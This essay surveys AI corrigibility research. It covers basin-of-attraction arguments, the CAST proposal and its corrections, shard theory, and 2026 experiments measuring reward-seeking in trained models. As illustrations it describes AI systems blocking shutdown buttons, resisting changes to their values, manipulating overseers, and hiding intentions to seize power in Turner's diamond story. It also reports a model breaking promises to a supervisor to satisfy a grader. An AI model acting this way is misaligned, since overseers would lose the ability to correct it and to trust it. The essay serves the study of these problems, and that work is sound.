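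He accepts that some small changes to a mind would ruin its corrigibility, so designers have to choose a kind of agent whose likely successors stay corrigible. He also excludes agents that are corrigible only as a means to something else, such as the robot in the off-switch game, which defers because it wants what is best for the person. If the robot's conclusion about what is best differs slightly from the one the person would reach on reflection, the two can become adversaries.

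In a 2020 discussion, a commenter called Vaniver pointed out that people use the idea of self-correcting corrigibility for two claims, which differ in who does the correcting. One is that a corrigible agent stays corrigible because it notices and repairs its own errors. The other is that a partly corrigible agent helps people to finish making it corrigible. There is also a weaker version, in which the agent merely lets its engineers work on it.

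| Who moves the system towards corrigibility | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent | It notices its own drift while it still wants to reverse it |
| The agent and its engineers | It reports its faults, and the engineers know how to fix them |
| The engineers | It doesn't interfere, and they can find its faults without its help |

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes getting an agent into the basin a different way, by making corrigibility its only goal. He calls this CAST, for "corrigibility as singular target" (Harms 2024, *0. CAST*). The agent would aim to keep its principal, a person or group, able to correct the agent's flaws and mistakes.

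Corrigibility is the agent's only goal because any other goal would compete with it. If the agent also cared about its task, a fixed bonus for corrigibility or a fixed penalty for defying a request would be too small once the task became valuable enough. An agent with Harms's single goal would do the task only because its principal had asked for it, so the task would give it no reason to resist the principal's control.

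An agent with this design still pursues goals. Harms regards the design as compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the agent can be an expected utility maximizer in the ordinary sense. Like Arthur, it avoids Thornley's theorem because it cares whether it has tampered with the button.

Harms argues that hardly any other useful goal has this property. An agent that wants paperclips will protect its desire for paperclips, and one that wants 60 percent paperclips and 40 percent staples will protect that mixture. A machine that wanted only to switch itself off wouldn't defend itself, but it would be useless. A corrigible agent does useful work and also accepts changes to what it wants. Harms therefore expects an almost corrigible agent to help, or at least not to resist, when its makers try to make it fully corrigible. He also thinks that corrigibility is a much simpler concept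 than human values, and so easier to train into an agent.

His plan starts with a model that predicts text or video and trains it on examples of corrigible behaviour. Researchers then expose it very gradually to unfamiliar tasks, look for the smallest lapses, and add those to the training data. They increase its intelligence only when they are confident that its corrigibility is deep, and they stop or reverse the increase if something odd happens. Later the agent helps, for instance by proposing tests to run on an uninformed copy of itself.

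Harms doubts Christiano's claim that corrigibility will emerge by itself in agents trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. His doubt seems reasonable, since an overseer in a hurry may just want the job done. He also acknowledges that learning may make an almost corrigible agent less corrigible over time, and he doesn't know whether this would outweigh the opposing tendency to become more corrigible.

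Even a fully corrigible agent would be dangerous. If its principal asked for a biological weapon, the agent would check repeatedly that the request was not a mistake and then build the weapon. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms called the plan extremely dangerous and said it would be much wiser to slow down AI development. At that time, essentially nobody had tested the idea with a benchmark or a training run.

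### The flaws Harms found

In November 2025 Harms published three corrections to his own work. The most striking concerns his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. He had proposed that the agent maximize its principal's power, meaning how much the outcome depends on what the principal wants. In a simplified form, the quantity is

$$\text{power}=E_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

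Here *v* and *v′* are two sets of values drawn separately from a fixed range that people might hold. The function *f*(*x*, *y*) gives the outcome the agent brings about when the principal has values *x* and asks for what values *y* favour. The formula is the value, by the standard of *v*, of the outcome when the principal asks for what *v* favours, minus the value, by the same standard, of the outcome when the principal asks for what *v′* favours.

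Suppose half of all principals like tea and half like coffee. Each values the drink they like at 10, the other at 0, and having the kitchen destroyed at −100. An obedient agent brings whatever the principal asks for. The score is 0 when *v* and *v′* are the same, because the two terms cancel, and 10 − 0 = 10 when they differ, so the average is 5.

Another agent brings the drink only if the request *doesn't* match what the principal really likes, and destroys the kitchen if it does. The terms still cancel when *v* and *v′* are the same. When they differ, the first term is 10 and the second is −100, so the score is 110 and the average is 55. This agent scores far higher under the formula. In real life people usually ask for what they like, so it would destroy the kitchen almost every time. Harms concluded that his formula rewards an agent for ruining the universe, and added that none of the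 researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed.

Dropping the subtracted term fixes the problem in the example, because the obedient agent then averages 10 and the destructive one −45. But when a request is vague, the revised formula favours serving the values people typically have, which may mean the agent accumulates power until the request becomes clearer. Harms rejected the formula and kept it only as a cautionary example.

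His correction to the basin metaphor distinguishes two senses of "close". Two minds can be close because they are about equally corrigible or because a small change would turn one into the other, and being close in one sense doesn't guarantee being close in the other. If some neural networks could come very near to perfect corrigibility but none could reach it, those networks would be almost at the bottom of the basin in the first sense, but getting the rest of the way would require an entirely different kind of machine. Harms's plan also involves large, deliberate redesigns, any of which might throw an agent out of the basin.

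Finally, he came to expect engineers to run out of useful feedback long before an agent is deeply corrigible. A mechanic who tinkers with an engine until it stops grinding may not have fixed the problem, but people can find that out by driving the car. Finding out by running a very powerful AI could be catastrophic, so engineers need a theory of minds to know what else to check.

Harms still thinks that corrigibility is a better target than human values. A reviewer of *0. CAST* was less troubled by the flaws than Harms was. The reviewer doubted that a formula matters for systems built as they are now, agreed that the basin offers a weaker advantage than the metaphor suggests, and saw the loss of feedback as a problem with current training and testing rather than with the choice of goal. The reviewer seems right about the formula, since nobody had trained an agent on it. The corrections about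 the basin and feedback apply to Christiano's proposal as much as to Harms's.

### Many ways to drift

Byrnes had questioned in 2020 whether this basin exists. A ball rests at the bottom of a bowl only if the sides slope up in every direction. Similarly, corrigibility has a basin only if something pulls the agent back from each of the huge number of ways its mind can change as it learns and reflects. If there are a million such ways, and the agent has an independent 99.999 percent chance of being pulled back from each, the chance that it is pulled back from all of them is about one in 22,000.

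One reader replied that the same reasoning would prove that valleys don't exist, because the ground at the bottom of a valley must rise in infinitely many directions. Those directions aren't independent, since the geology that raises the ground on one side usually raises it on the others too. The reader also argued that only likely changes matter. Most possible changes to a working mind would make it worse at its tasks, so learning and self-modification will follow relatively few directions, and corrigibility has to be stable only along those.

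Byrnes answered that a spot chosen in advance, such as a random longitude and latitude, is unlikely to be the bottom of a valley. He also doubted that the likely changes are few, since every insight an agent might have is a different change.

Rohin Shah objected to treating the changes as random. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, he argued, yet the glasses in his house are mostly intact because the people handling them know what they are doing. An intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible would likewise avoid changes that make it less corrigible, and this explains its resistance to such changes in every direction without a separate reason for each.

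This is a good reply about changes the agent can foresee, but Byrnes's better argument concerns changes it can't foresee. An agent doesn't know what it will think until it has thought it, and by then it may no longer want to go back. He gives the example of an AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes, as a corrigible agent might. It reads a psychology book, realizes how much the supervisor loves her best friend, and gradually comes to care about the friend too. It then decides to help the supervisor with everything unless she tries to hurt the friend. She probably never will, but the agent has stopped being corrigible, and each step towards that seemed to follow from its devotion to her.

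Another of Byrnes's examples shows how hard it is to define "almost corrigible". An agent that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs, looks more than 99.9 percent corrigible. But it will work against anyone who tries to remove the exception. Byrnes accepted that there may be a definition on which a 95 percent corrigible agent helps people correct the remaining 5 percent, and he thought finding one would be very useful.

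Shah thought such drift was a problem for every goal, and that agents get better at avoiding it as they become more capable. Byrnes agreed that it isn't specific to corrigibility, but said people were offering the basin as the solution to it. He asked which comes first as an agent learns, the ability to keep its goals stable or the ability to do great damage if they change. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about the order.

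He conceded that the basin would exist if people could measure corrigibility perfectly, because training could then correct every lapse. But a deceptive agent and a corrigible one can take the same actions for different reasons, so measuring actions alone can't distinguish them.

### Hard cases and human values

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, doubted that corrigibility is as simple as it looks. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums while dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. A valet who puts flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top is manipulating the billionaire. A corrigible valet brings a representative selection, or asks what the billionaire wants to base his decision on.

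But suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery. Should the valet coax him into admitting it? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is wrong about what he was like then. Or suppose he wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet can then shape what the billionaire will value, and many very different lessons would fit the billionaire's vague initial ideas.

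A list of forbidden methods doesn't settle these cases. If an AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation, it can obey every rule against threats and lies and still decide the result. Armstrong concludes that one has to judge corrigibility by comparing what people end up believing and valuing with what they should have ended up believing and valuing. The AI must then work out human values first, and once it has, corrigibility adds little. He still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful while people are building safer systems.

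Christiano replied that an agent's aims matter and that one can ask the agent about them. If his AI said it was trying to make him believe something, he would tell it to stop, and it would. If it lied, further questions would probably expose inconsistencies, unless it built up an elaborate set of lies. He thought a series of such tests could separate an AI that behaves corrigibly from one that is working hard to deceive him, with little in between.

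Armstrong answered that a true statement can also mislead. The valet could say that he is helping the billionaire to write his will as well as possible. Another commenter described an AI that is always honest but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy, and argues so clearly that people accept its wrong arguments. Questioning the AI would reveal nothing wrong. If "corrigible" means corrigible to the person *before* the conversation, nothing pulls the AI back to that person's original views. If it means corrigible to the person as they are now, the AI can move the basin itself. Christiano chose the current person. He wanted AI to influence people's values only in ways they would want, and didn't hope to rule out moral error.

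*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) extends this objection to the overseer. An overseer and a corrigible AI together form a larger agent, and the overseer's ideology or habit of choosing flattering advisers may distort that agent's values. Concluding that the pair is safe requires assuming that human values have a broad basin too. If they do, designers who try to teach an AI human values directly also have room for error, and corrigibility loses part of its advantage. One reader replied that corrigibility at least reduces the risk of fixing the wrong values permanently. The post's author wasn't convinced, because an overseer who doesn't want to hear counterarguments could fix them just as firmly.

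These cases are a serious problem for anyone who expects corrigibility to lead to a good future. They matter less for the off-switch, where it is usually obvious what the overseer wants. Persuasion is the exception, because an agent that never touches the button may still talk its overseer out of pressing it, and it is hard to say which ways of doing so are legitimate.

### Running out of visible faults

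Jeremy Gillen, who had already helped persuade Harms of two of his three corrections, made the most detailed case against relying on the basin. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025), he accepts that corrigibility would let engineers test an agent, find problems and fix them. But he expects this process to stall once the engineers have removed all the faults they can detect, with the important ones still remaining.

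He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear but can be tested only on a lake. Early versions leak or handle badly, and the builders soon fix that. Most of the work is preparing for what they can't observe on the lake, such as the force of the largest waves, the effects of salt and sea life, and mistakes by the crew. Good builders estimate these, test the parts separately and add a margin of safety, because they will lose the ship if they fix only what goes wrong on the lake.

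An AI's corrigibility still has to hold after it has helped with, say, ten large research projects. By then the AI has redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, learned from its mistakes, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Its engineers tested it before any of this happened.

Suppose an agent starts with 100 faults, of which 90 show up in tests and 10 appear only after such a change. If each round of testing removes half of the remaining visible faults, fewer than one visible fault is left on average after seven rounds. The test results then look excellent, but all 10 hidden faults remain.

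Gillen takes his examples of hidden faults from human psychology. People can have a desire they never notice until it becomes achievable. They can follow good habits for years, then drop them when they discover they don't endorse them. Someone may behave well to please an imagined mentor, but stop consulting the mentor on subjects they know more about than the mentor does. In each case, a test under the earlier conditions would have found nothing wrong.

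He thinks current training methods make this worse, because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, and engineers can't tell whether this has removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test. Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help, because a model may have no thoughts about a desire it hasn't discovered yet, and a more capable one may foresee the effect of writing a thought down.

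He grants that better tools for looking inside models would improve the odds somewhat, but expects the benefit to level off quickly. He concludes that the intended corrigibility will almost certainly not survive. He foresees only one good outcome, in which engineers or their AI systems notice how bad they are at finding and fixing problems and push for a pause while researchers develop systems whose beliefs and desires people can read.

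Some readers questioned the comparison with ships because shipbuilders don't have to wait ten years to learn about rust. They can put scratched joints in warm seawater, produce a decade of corrosion in a month, and then test the joints' strength. These readers thought AI researchers might find similar shortcuts. Gillen answers that applying results from safe tests to dangerous conditions takes a theory, such as shipbuilders' knowledge of what rust does to steel. In Gillen's view, AI researchers don't have a good enough theory, since nobody knows what a decade of reflection does to a trained goal.

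### Can the agent give a warning?

Unlike a ship, a corrigible agent can report its own faults. Gillen thought this would help little, because before the change the agent can only speculate about its future faults, as its engineers do, and afterwards it may no longer want their help. A reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the agent begins to notice a problem and still wants to report it.

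Gillen agreed that there could be, but thought most of his examples were too abrupt for it. People usually change their minds at once when they see that they don't endorse a habit. Another reader pointed out that people often take a long time to give up a habit they no longer endorse. People who lose their religion also tend to do so in stages, with small doubts and a growing suspicion that they will change their minds. A believer who takes each doubt to a pastor may stay in the church for years. Engineers would play the pastor's role for an AI, and Gillen accepted that this sometimes works. He added that people often don't realize they are changing their minds until the end, and that an AI able to improve itself would have more at stake and more ways to act on its conclusion.

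He ended up denying that a warning must come either too early or too late. He thought there are many paths between the two, and that they are hard to catch. This claim is weaker than saying the basin doesn't exist. It implies that the agent's help is unreliable, and how unreliable depends on how fast each change happens, which people could measure in existing models.

A reader asked whether the whole argument assumes that the agent starts without a truly corrigible motivation. If it has one, reflection will reveal it, and the storm does no harm. Gillen called this closer to a conclusion than a premise, because training leaves many features of an agent undetermined, so the agent is unlikely to start without flaws, and iteration won't fix large classes of them. The reader then realized that the argument needs, as evidence, a long list of separate ways an agent could be badly wrong from the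 start and a list of events that could expose these flaws.

It matters whether the faults are separate. Suppose there are 20 possible hidden faults, each with a 20 percent chance of being present. If they are independent, an agent has about a 1 percent chance of having none of them. If they share a single cause, so that either all 20 are present or none is, that chance is 80 percent. It is 82 percent if the faults are independent but each has only a 1 percent chance of being present. Gillen estimates the number and likelihood of such faults by thinking through how a mind might work, and he admits that this could bias the result in either direction. His near-certainty rests on figures that nobody has measured. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions also applies here, since a large number of possible faults doesn't show that a fault is likely unless we know which ones training tends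 to produce.

### Where the shutdown theorem comes back

Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to Arthur or to Harms's agent as their designers describe them, because both care about tampering. But it is relevant to some similar agents. The agent with the exception for frogs prefers to keep running whenever a shutdown would doom the frogs, and it cares more about that than about tampering, so it blocks the button in exactly those cases. An agent that is partly corrigible and partly devoted to a task blocks the button when the task becomes valuable enough.

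The difficulty also arises for agents that defer because they are learning what people want. One of Gillen's critics preferred this design and argued that an agent that reasons well about evidence can always change its mind. Thirty bits of contrary evidence, which would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence if its view were right, should make it look for a new theory of what people value. Gillen replied that such an agent stops being corrigible after enough updates. The critic agreed that it would eventually stop deferring to people who kept changing their minds without good reason, and thought it should. But this agent has the same problem as the robot in the off-switch game, which bypasses the person once it trusts its own judgment more than the person's. Christiano's agent avoids this particular problem because its overseer wants the button to work even when the agent is sure pressing it is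 a mistake.

Byrnes and Gillen mostly describe a different problem, generalization. The theorem derives an agent's behavior from preferences that are already known. Byrnes and Gillen ask which preferences training has produced and whether they will last in untested conditions. A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by choosing a goal that violates one of its premises, but choosing a goal doesn't ensure that the agent has learned it.

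The two problems are connected, because an agent that loses its corrigible disposition keeps whatever other goals it has acquired. If those goals satisfy the theorem's premises, the agent has a reason to stop its engineers from restoring the disposition. The engineers have time to try again after an error that leaves the agent inside the basin, but they may not if the error carries a capable agent out of it. Being able to tell how close an agent is to the edge before giving it more power therefore matters more than the size of the basin.

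## Shards: learned values that apply in context

Harms and Christiano each choose a disposition first and then ask how to train an agent to have it. Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, started instead with training and asked what reinforcement learning produces in a brain or a neural network. Their shard theory holds that the result is usually a collection of shards rather than a single goal. Shards are learned influences on decisions that are active in some situations and inactive in others.

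### How reward makes a shard

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates shards with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, their brain's reward system activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many smiles, the person develops a friendship shard, which is a tendency to have such thoughts in similar situations.

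Turner and Pope use the example of a baby who likes juice to explain how a shard becomes more complex. She starts with a reflex to grab any juice in front of her. One day there is juice behind her, and she happens to turn around and grabs it by reflex. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so she becomes more likely to turn towards juice that she knows about but can't see. Over many such episodes, her reflexes become connected to her picture of the world, and then to simple planning.

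The baby's planning has to combine several shards, or she would keep turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult. Turner and Pope call this process bidding, by which they mean only that an active juice shard makes her more likely to adopt plans that lead to juice. The shard does only what past rewards have strengthened. They estimated that most shards optimize only in the sense that a thermostat does.

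In this account, the training algorithm uses reward to select which computations to strengthen, but reward is not usually what the agent is trying to get. A network can earn a lot of reward without having any concept of it. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may become disposed to put away rubbish, not to seek reward. Turner still expected agents to develop a fairly weak shard for reward itself. He reasoned that an agent can't aim at reward until it understands its own training, and that other shards will already guide most of its decisions by then.

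### Claims about values and claims about safety

Turner and Pope's account predicts that a trained network will have several goals, each active in particular contexts. The network's reward history should help to predict which goal is active where, and each goal should consist of smaller parts that researchers can change separately.

A network could fit all three predictions and still be dangerous, because some of its shards might be harmful. To show that such agents can be safe, researchers would also have to show that designers can produce the shards they want, that these shards will control the agent's behaviour when the stakes are high, and that the shards will survive once the agent can examine and change itself.

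Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety and decision theory, accepts shard theory as a possible model of human values but worries about building an AI that learns its own values this way. People with different genes and upbringings already learn different values, and an AI's equivalents of genes and upbringing would probably lie far outside the human range. Most people are also at least partly selfish, and Dai hadn't seen a plan for training an AI that isn't.

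The podcast AXRP (2023) described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Critics think Turner and Pope overstate the role of learning even in people, since twin studies suggest that genes explain some of the variation in people's biases. Turner answered that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, though he doubts evolution hard-wired it. Genes could affect how people learn without specifying what they end up valuing.

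### Dogs and diamonds

To illustrate how a shard agent decides, Turner describes someone who cares about dogs and diamonds, each in certain situations. Suppose in the park she values an hour with dogs as much as three diamonds, but at work she values one diamond as much as three hours with dogs. In the park, she swaps four diamonds for two hours with dogs, which she plans to use later. At work, she swaps the two hours for one diamond. She has lost three diamonds and gained nothing, although she liked each swap when she made it.

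This is a money pump like the professor's, except that her preferences are consistent within each context and form a cycle only when she moves between contexts. No fixed utility function over diamonds and hours describes her, though one over whole histories could, since some such function can describe anyone.

She can also plan. Turner points out that a shard agent may be very good at choosing actions by their consequences. But it has no single objective that it optimizes in every situation.

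Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent has a single ranking of lotteries. An agent whose ranking changes with the context doesn't have one, so the theorem can't predict its behaviour across contexts. But its preferences within a single context may meet all six premises, and in that context it will block the button.

Suppose training has produced two shards in the agent from the button example. One favours getting work done and assigns the usual values, 5 to leaving the button alone and 9 to blocking it. The other is active when the agent recognizes that a plan would interfere with its off-switch, and subtracts 6 from the value of that plan. Blocking the button is now worth 3, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent also considers moving its work to another data centre, which would disconnect the button as a side effect. If nothing in training resembled this, the second shard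 may stay inactive. The move is then worth 9, and the agent makes it.

### The diamond proposal

In 2022 Turner described how ordinary training might give an AI a chosen value. He used diamonds instead of human values to keep the problem simple. The story has four main stages:

1. Developers train a network on a large body of data so that it learns concepts such as "diamond". It then learns to move around by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds.
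2. They reward the agent for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Because the network already has the concept of a diamond, the simplest change that earns more reward is a tendency to approach diamonds.
3. They set harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Diamonds are then the common factor in everything that reward strengthens.
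4. The agent learns how its own training works. It already makes most decisions on the basis of diamonds, so it predicts that losing this value would mean fewer diamonds, and protects the value from further training.

The AI in Turner's story kills everyone, but this doesn't count as a failure because he was testing only whether developers could instill the value. The AI has also learned to seek power, because that was useful in many of its tasks, and it hides its intentions until it can take over. Finally it merges its shards into one stable utility function, which prevents a kind of loss it was prone to before. For example, it might have stopped to look at a nearby diamond and missed a brief chance to acquire a hundred others, when it could have looked at the nearby one afterwards.

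So even in a story by one of shard theory's founders, the agent eventually becomes a maximizer. Before then, it also resists changes to its values, which is the behaviour that made the shutdown problem hard. Turner doesn't expect it to maximize only diamonds, however. He thinks an agent that cares about just one such quantity would be unnatural and extremely hard to produce.

Nate Soares, first author on the 2015 corrigibility paper, criticized the plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that tasks hard enough to make the agent intelligent would also reward many other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent's value for diamonds might itself be split into separate attractions, such as to glittering things, to stones cut in a certain style, or to being near diamonds rather than to diamonds existing.

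His main objection is about what happens when the agent starts to reflect. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by caring more about distant people or less about nearby ones. Similarly, a person might loudly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and after reflection only the unease might remain. We therefore can't predict whether a value will survive reflection from how strongly it shows in everyday behaviour.

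Turner agreed that the agent would develop other shards and that the diamond shard might not form properly, but he considered the second problem a research question rather than a fatal flaw. He asked why a fondness for glittering things should replace the diamond shard instead of existing alongside it. He argued that an agent that bases most of its decisions on diamonds won't, when it reflects on its values, adopt a utility function that it expects to produce few diamonds. He thought the values most at risk are those that directly oppose other powerful values and have little influence while the agent reflects. Values that merely compete for resources can coexist, as when an agent makes diamonds from one comet and staples from another.

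This answers Soares only if the right shard controls the agent's behaviour during reflection. One commenter argued that reflection will favour the few shards most closely tied to the agent's planning, such as a drive to do science or gain power. In their example, people who feel an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it treat the urge as a quirk to plan around, unlike a belief that eating ice cream is morally good. The commenter expected many of an agent's safety properties to resemble the urge. If so, an agent that holds back only when it notices its off-switch may, on reflection, decide to remove that tendency. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more context, in which developers can reward the agent for reaching the right conclusions.

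Others looked for evidence in people. One commenter asked whether people stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful, since they too have many separate desires rather than a single desire to pass on their genes. Another replied that people with more education and income have fewer children, and that contraception, pets and consumer goods let them satisfy many of the same desires in other ways. The first commenter answered that most people in rich countries still have children, whereas MIRI's pessimists expect an AI to keep none of the value its developers intended. The comparison suggests that a collection of values can drift far from the purpose that shaped it without losing all connection to it.

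### Dai and Turner on what the agent becomes

Dai and Turner discussed the future of shard-based agents in the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner's 2024 post about misleading terms such as "reward" and "utility". Dai asked whether such an agent would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer, either because its shards merge into a compromise or because a few of them take over.

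Turner granted that many such agents would, but didn't think this implied much. He sees a utility function as a tool that an agent makes for its own purposes. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds may daydream about dogs at work and do her job badly, which leaves her with less of both. Given time and the ability to change herself, she will want a way of deciding that avoids this. But she won't adopt a utility function if she foresees that maximizing it would fill half the universe with tiny things that barely count as dogs and the other half with tiny things that barely count as diamonds, because that would be terrible by her present values. Any function she does adopt should mostly lead her to do things she already considers sensible, or at least have no bad results she can foresee. She also has little reason to work out rules for strange situations she never expects to face.

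Dai asked why she wouldn't go all the way and explicitly maximize a utility function that fully represents both values. This would prevent the two values from interfering with each other in situations she hadn't foreseen, and would make it easier to merge with other agents. He then gave three reasons why Turner's picture might not be safe:

- The shards may not be very intelligent or rational, so the agent could choose a bad utility function by mistake.
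- The function might suit the agent but not people, because its values, or their relative strengths, differ from ours.
- Competition might push agents to become more like maximizers before they are ready, or to build other AIs that are more competitive but riskier. People are already finding it hard to stop their own AI race.

The first of these reasons is a problem even for the agent with dogs and diamonds. A single exchange rate would protect her from the swaps, and any rate between a third of a diamond and three diamonds for an hour with dogs would be a compromise between her two contexts. Suppose each extra diamond or hour is worth as much to her as the first, and that a unit of resources produces either one diamond or one hour. At a rate of 1.1 diamonds per hour, she would spend everything on dogs, and at 0.9 she would spend everything on diamonds. If she foresees this, she can keep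 both dogs and diamonds by choosing a function that gives less weight to each extra unit. Turner's argument therefore works for results she can foresee, but gives less protection against the unpredictable ones that worry Dai.

His second reason doesn't depend on any mistake. An agent can reject a utility function that is bad by its present values, but those values give it no reason to reject one that is bad only for people.

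Turner also thought people were confusing two claims. He agreed that people will build AI systems that act autonomously and plan far ahead, especially if they train the systems to do so. He didn't believe that such systems will have the internal structure that classic theories of AI risk assume, in which one objective applies everywhere. He thought an agent that generalizes from many shards may behave quite differently from one that takes a single objective literally.

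Dai listed several reasons for expecting that structure anyway. Some people will want machines to do all their goal-directed thinking, and some developers will build whatever works without worrying about safety. He also gave some weight to coherence arguments. Another reason was reflective stability, which an agent has if it doesn't want to change its way of making decisions after thinking about it. Dai considered maximization the only known motivational structure that comes close to this, though he didn't rule out finding another. A shard agent isn't reflectively stable, because it has reasons to reform itself, and Dai thought shard theory's proponents hadn't explained how they would make the reform turn out well.

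Elsewhere, a defender of shard theory replied that people could leave this problem to an aligned AI that is smarter than they are. That may be right if they get such an AI, but they must first trust it to stay aligned while it works on how to stay aligned. Another participant doubted that the goal should be a perfect set of values that never changes. Dai didn't want to give an AI fixed values either, at least under present conditions. He objected that an approach that rejects utility functions still has to solve the problem that led people to study them.

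### How strong is the pressure towards one goal?

In the AI Impacts essay that accepted Shah's observation about twitching creatures, Katja Grace explains why conflict inside an agent matters even if its behaviour looks consistent from outside. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

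Her essay uses a software assistant to show how such conflicts waste resources. The assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. As with a money pump, both the user and the assistant have a reason to change how the assistant makes decisions. A competitor that doesn't waste money also has an advantage over it.

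Grace expects reform to preserve most of what an agent cares about. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one may settle on twelve, but it probably won't start to value something unrelated. She also expects the agent to pursue its goals more forcefully, because it no longer works against itself. But where it ends up depends on its initial preferences and how it detects and resolves conflicts between them, so her argument supports Soares's view of how sensitive the result is. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, though they have never been able to rewrite their own minds.

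She adds that a value can depend on context without being inconsistent. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no internal conflict if it cares which day it is. Similarly, the person with dogs and diamonds has a reason to change only if she regards the swaps as a loss. An agent's users may still want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together you have done worse than you could have.

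Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, complained that shard theory is barely a theory, because many machine-learning researchers already assume that neural networks are sets of simple heuristics. He thinks it leaves out the most interesting part of the process, which is how these heuristics combine into larger units that pursue goals more and more directly. In what he calls value systematization, someone who starts with ordinary moral habits, such as caring about other people's welfare, may come to treat them all as instances of one principle and become a utilitarian who judges everything by total welfare.

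A similar objection is that shard theory begins with shards like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that resemble rational agents negotiating with each other, without explaining the stages in between. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He had tried to write out how reflective planning with shards might work, but got stuck and decided to concentrate on experiments.

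Systematization could make a kind agent dangerous. Someone with the values "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" might combine them into a theory that permits killing for the greater good. A defender of shard theory asked how many children with those values abandon them as they grow into reflective adults. Few do, which is good evidence about people, but few people could carry out such a theory on a large scale.

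*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that values will remain contextual. It calls a system strongly coherent if its goals never change, or if it always chooses what maximizes a single utility function over states of the world. No known animal is like this. Fear, play and friendship probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but people and other mammals value them for their own sake. According to the post, pressure against waste affects how people act on their values but does not replace those values with a utility function. The post quotes Turner's description of utility as a "measuring stick" that helps an agent that values dogs and diamonds make sensible overall plans without using one utility function in every context.

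The post describes its claims as low-confidence speculation and calls for experiments on whether systems become more coherent as they grow or train for longer. This call seems right, because examples from biology show that intelligence doesn't require strong coherence but don't show what a mind would do if it could easily edit itself.

### Experiments on trained networks

The newest evidence counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be a weak influence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while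 OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. A model guided only by its developers' preferences and one guided only by the grader's will then do opposite things.

In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from early in training broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

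Turner argued that an agent would learn about its training too late for reward to become its main concern. A language model may have read a great deal about reinforcement learning before it undergoes any, which weakens that argument. But the findings still fit the broader idea of shards. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain situations. A model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. According to Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval rather than secretly pursuing a persistent goal. He warns that a model with a real long-term goal could behave the same way.

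*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate habits tied to one context, even if it starts out very unlikely, provided the training is diverse enough. If an agent trains on a hundred kinds of task, a habit that works in only one of them gets stronger only there, while a tendency to work out what earns reward can get stronger in all of them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies a related effect in which tendencies that are already strong get stronger faster, so an agent's starting dispositions affect what training turns it into. Both models are simplified, but together they suggest that a value is more likely to last if developers instill it before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

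Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found direct evidence that early values last. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then retrained most of them on a second object. To test the agents, they recorded which object each one reached first in mazes with two objects. Values from the first stage persisted even when the second stage never rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

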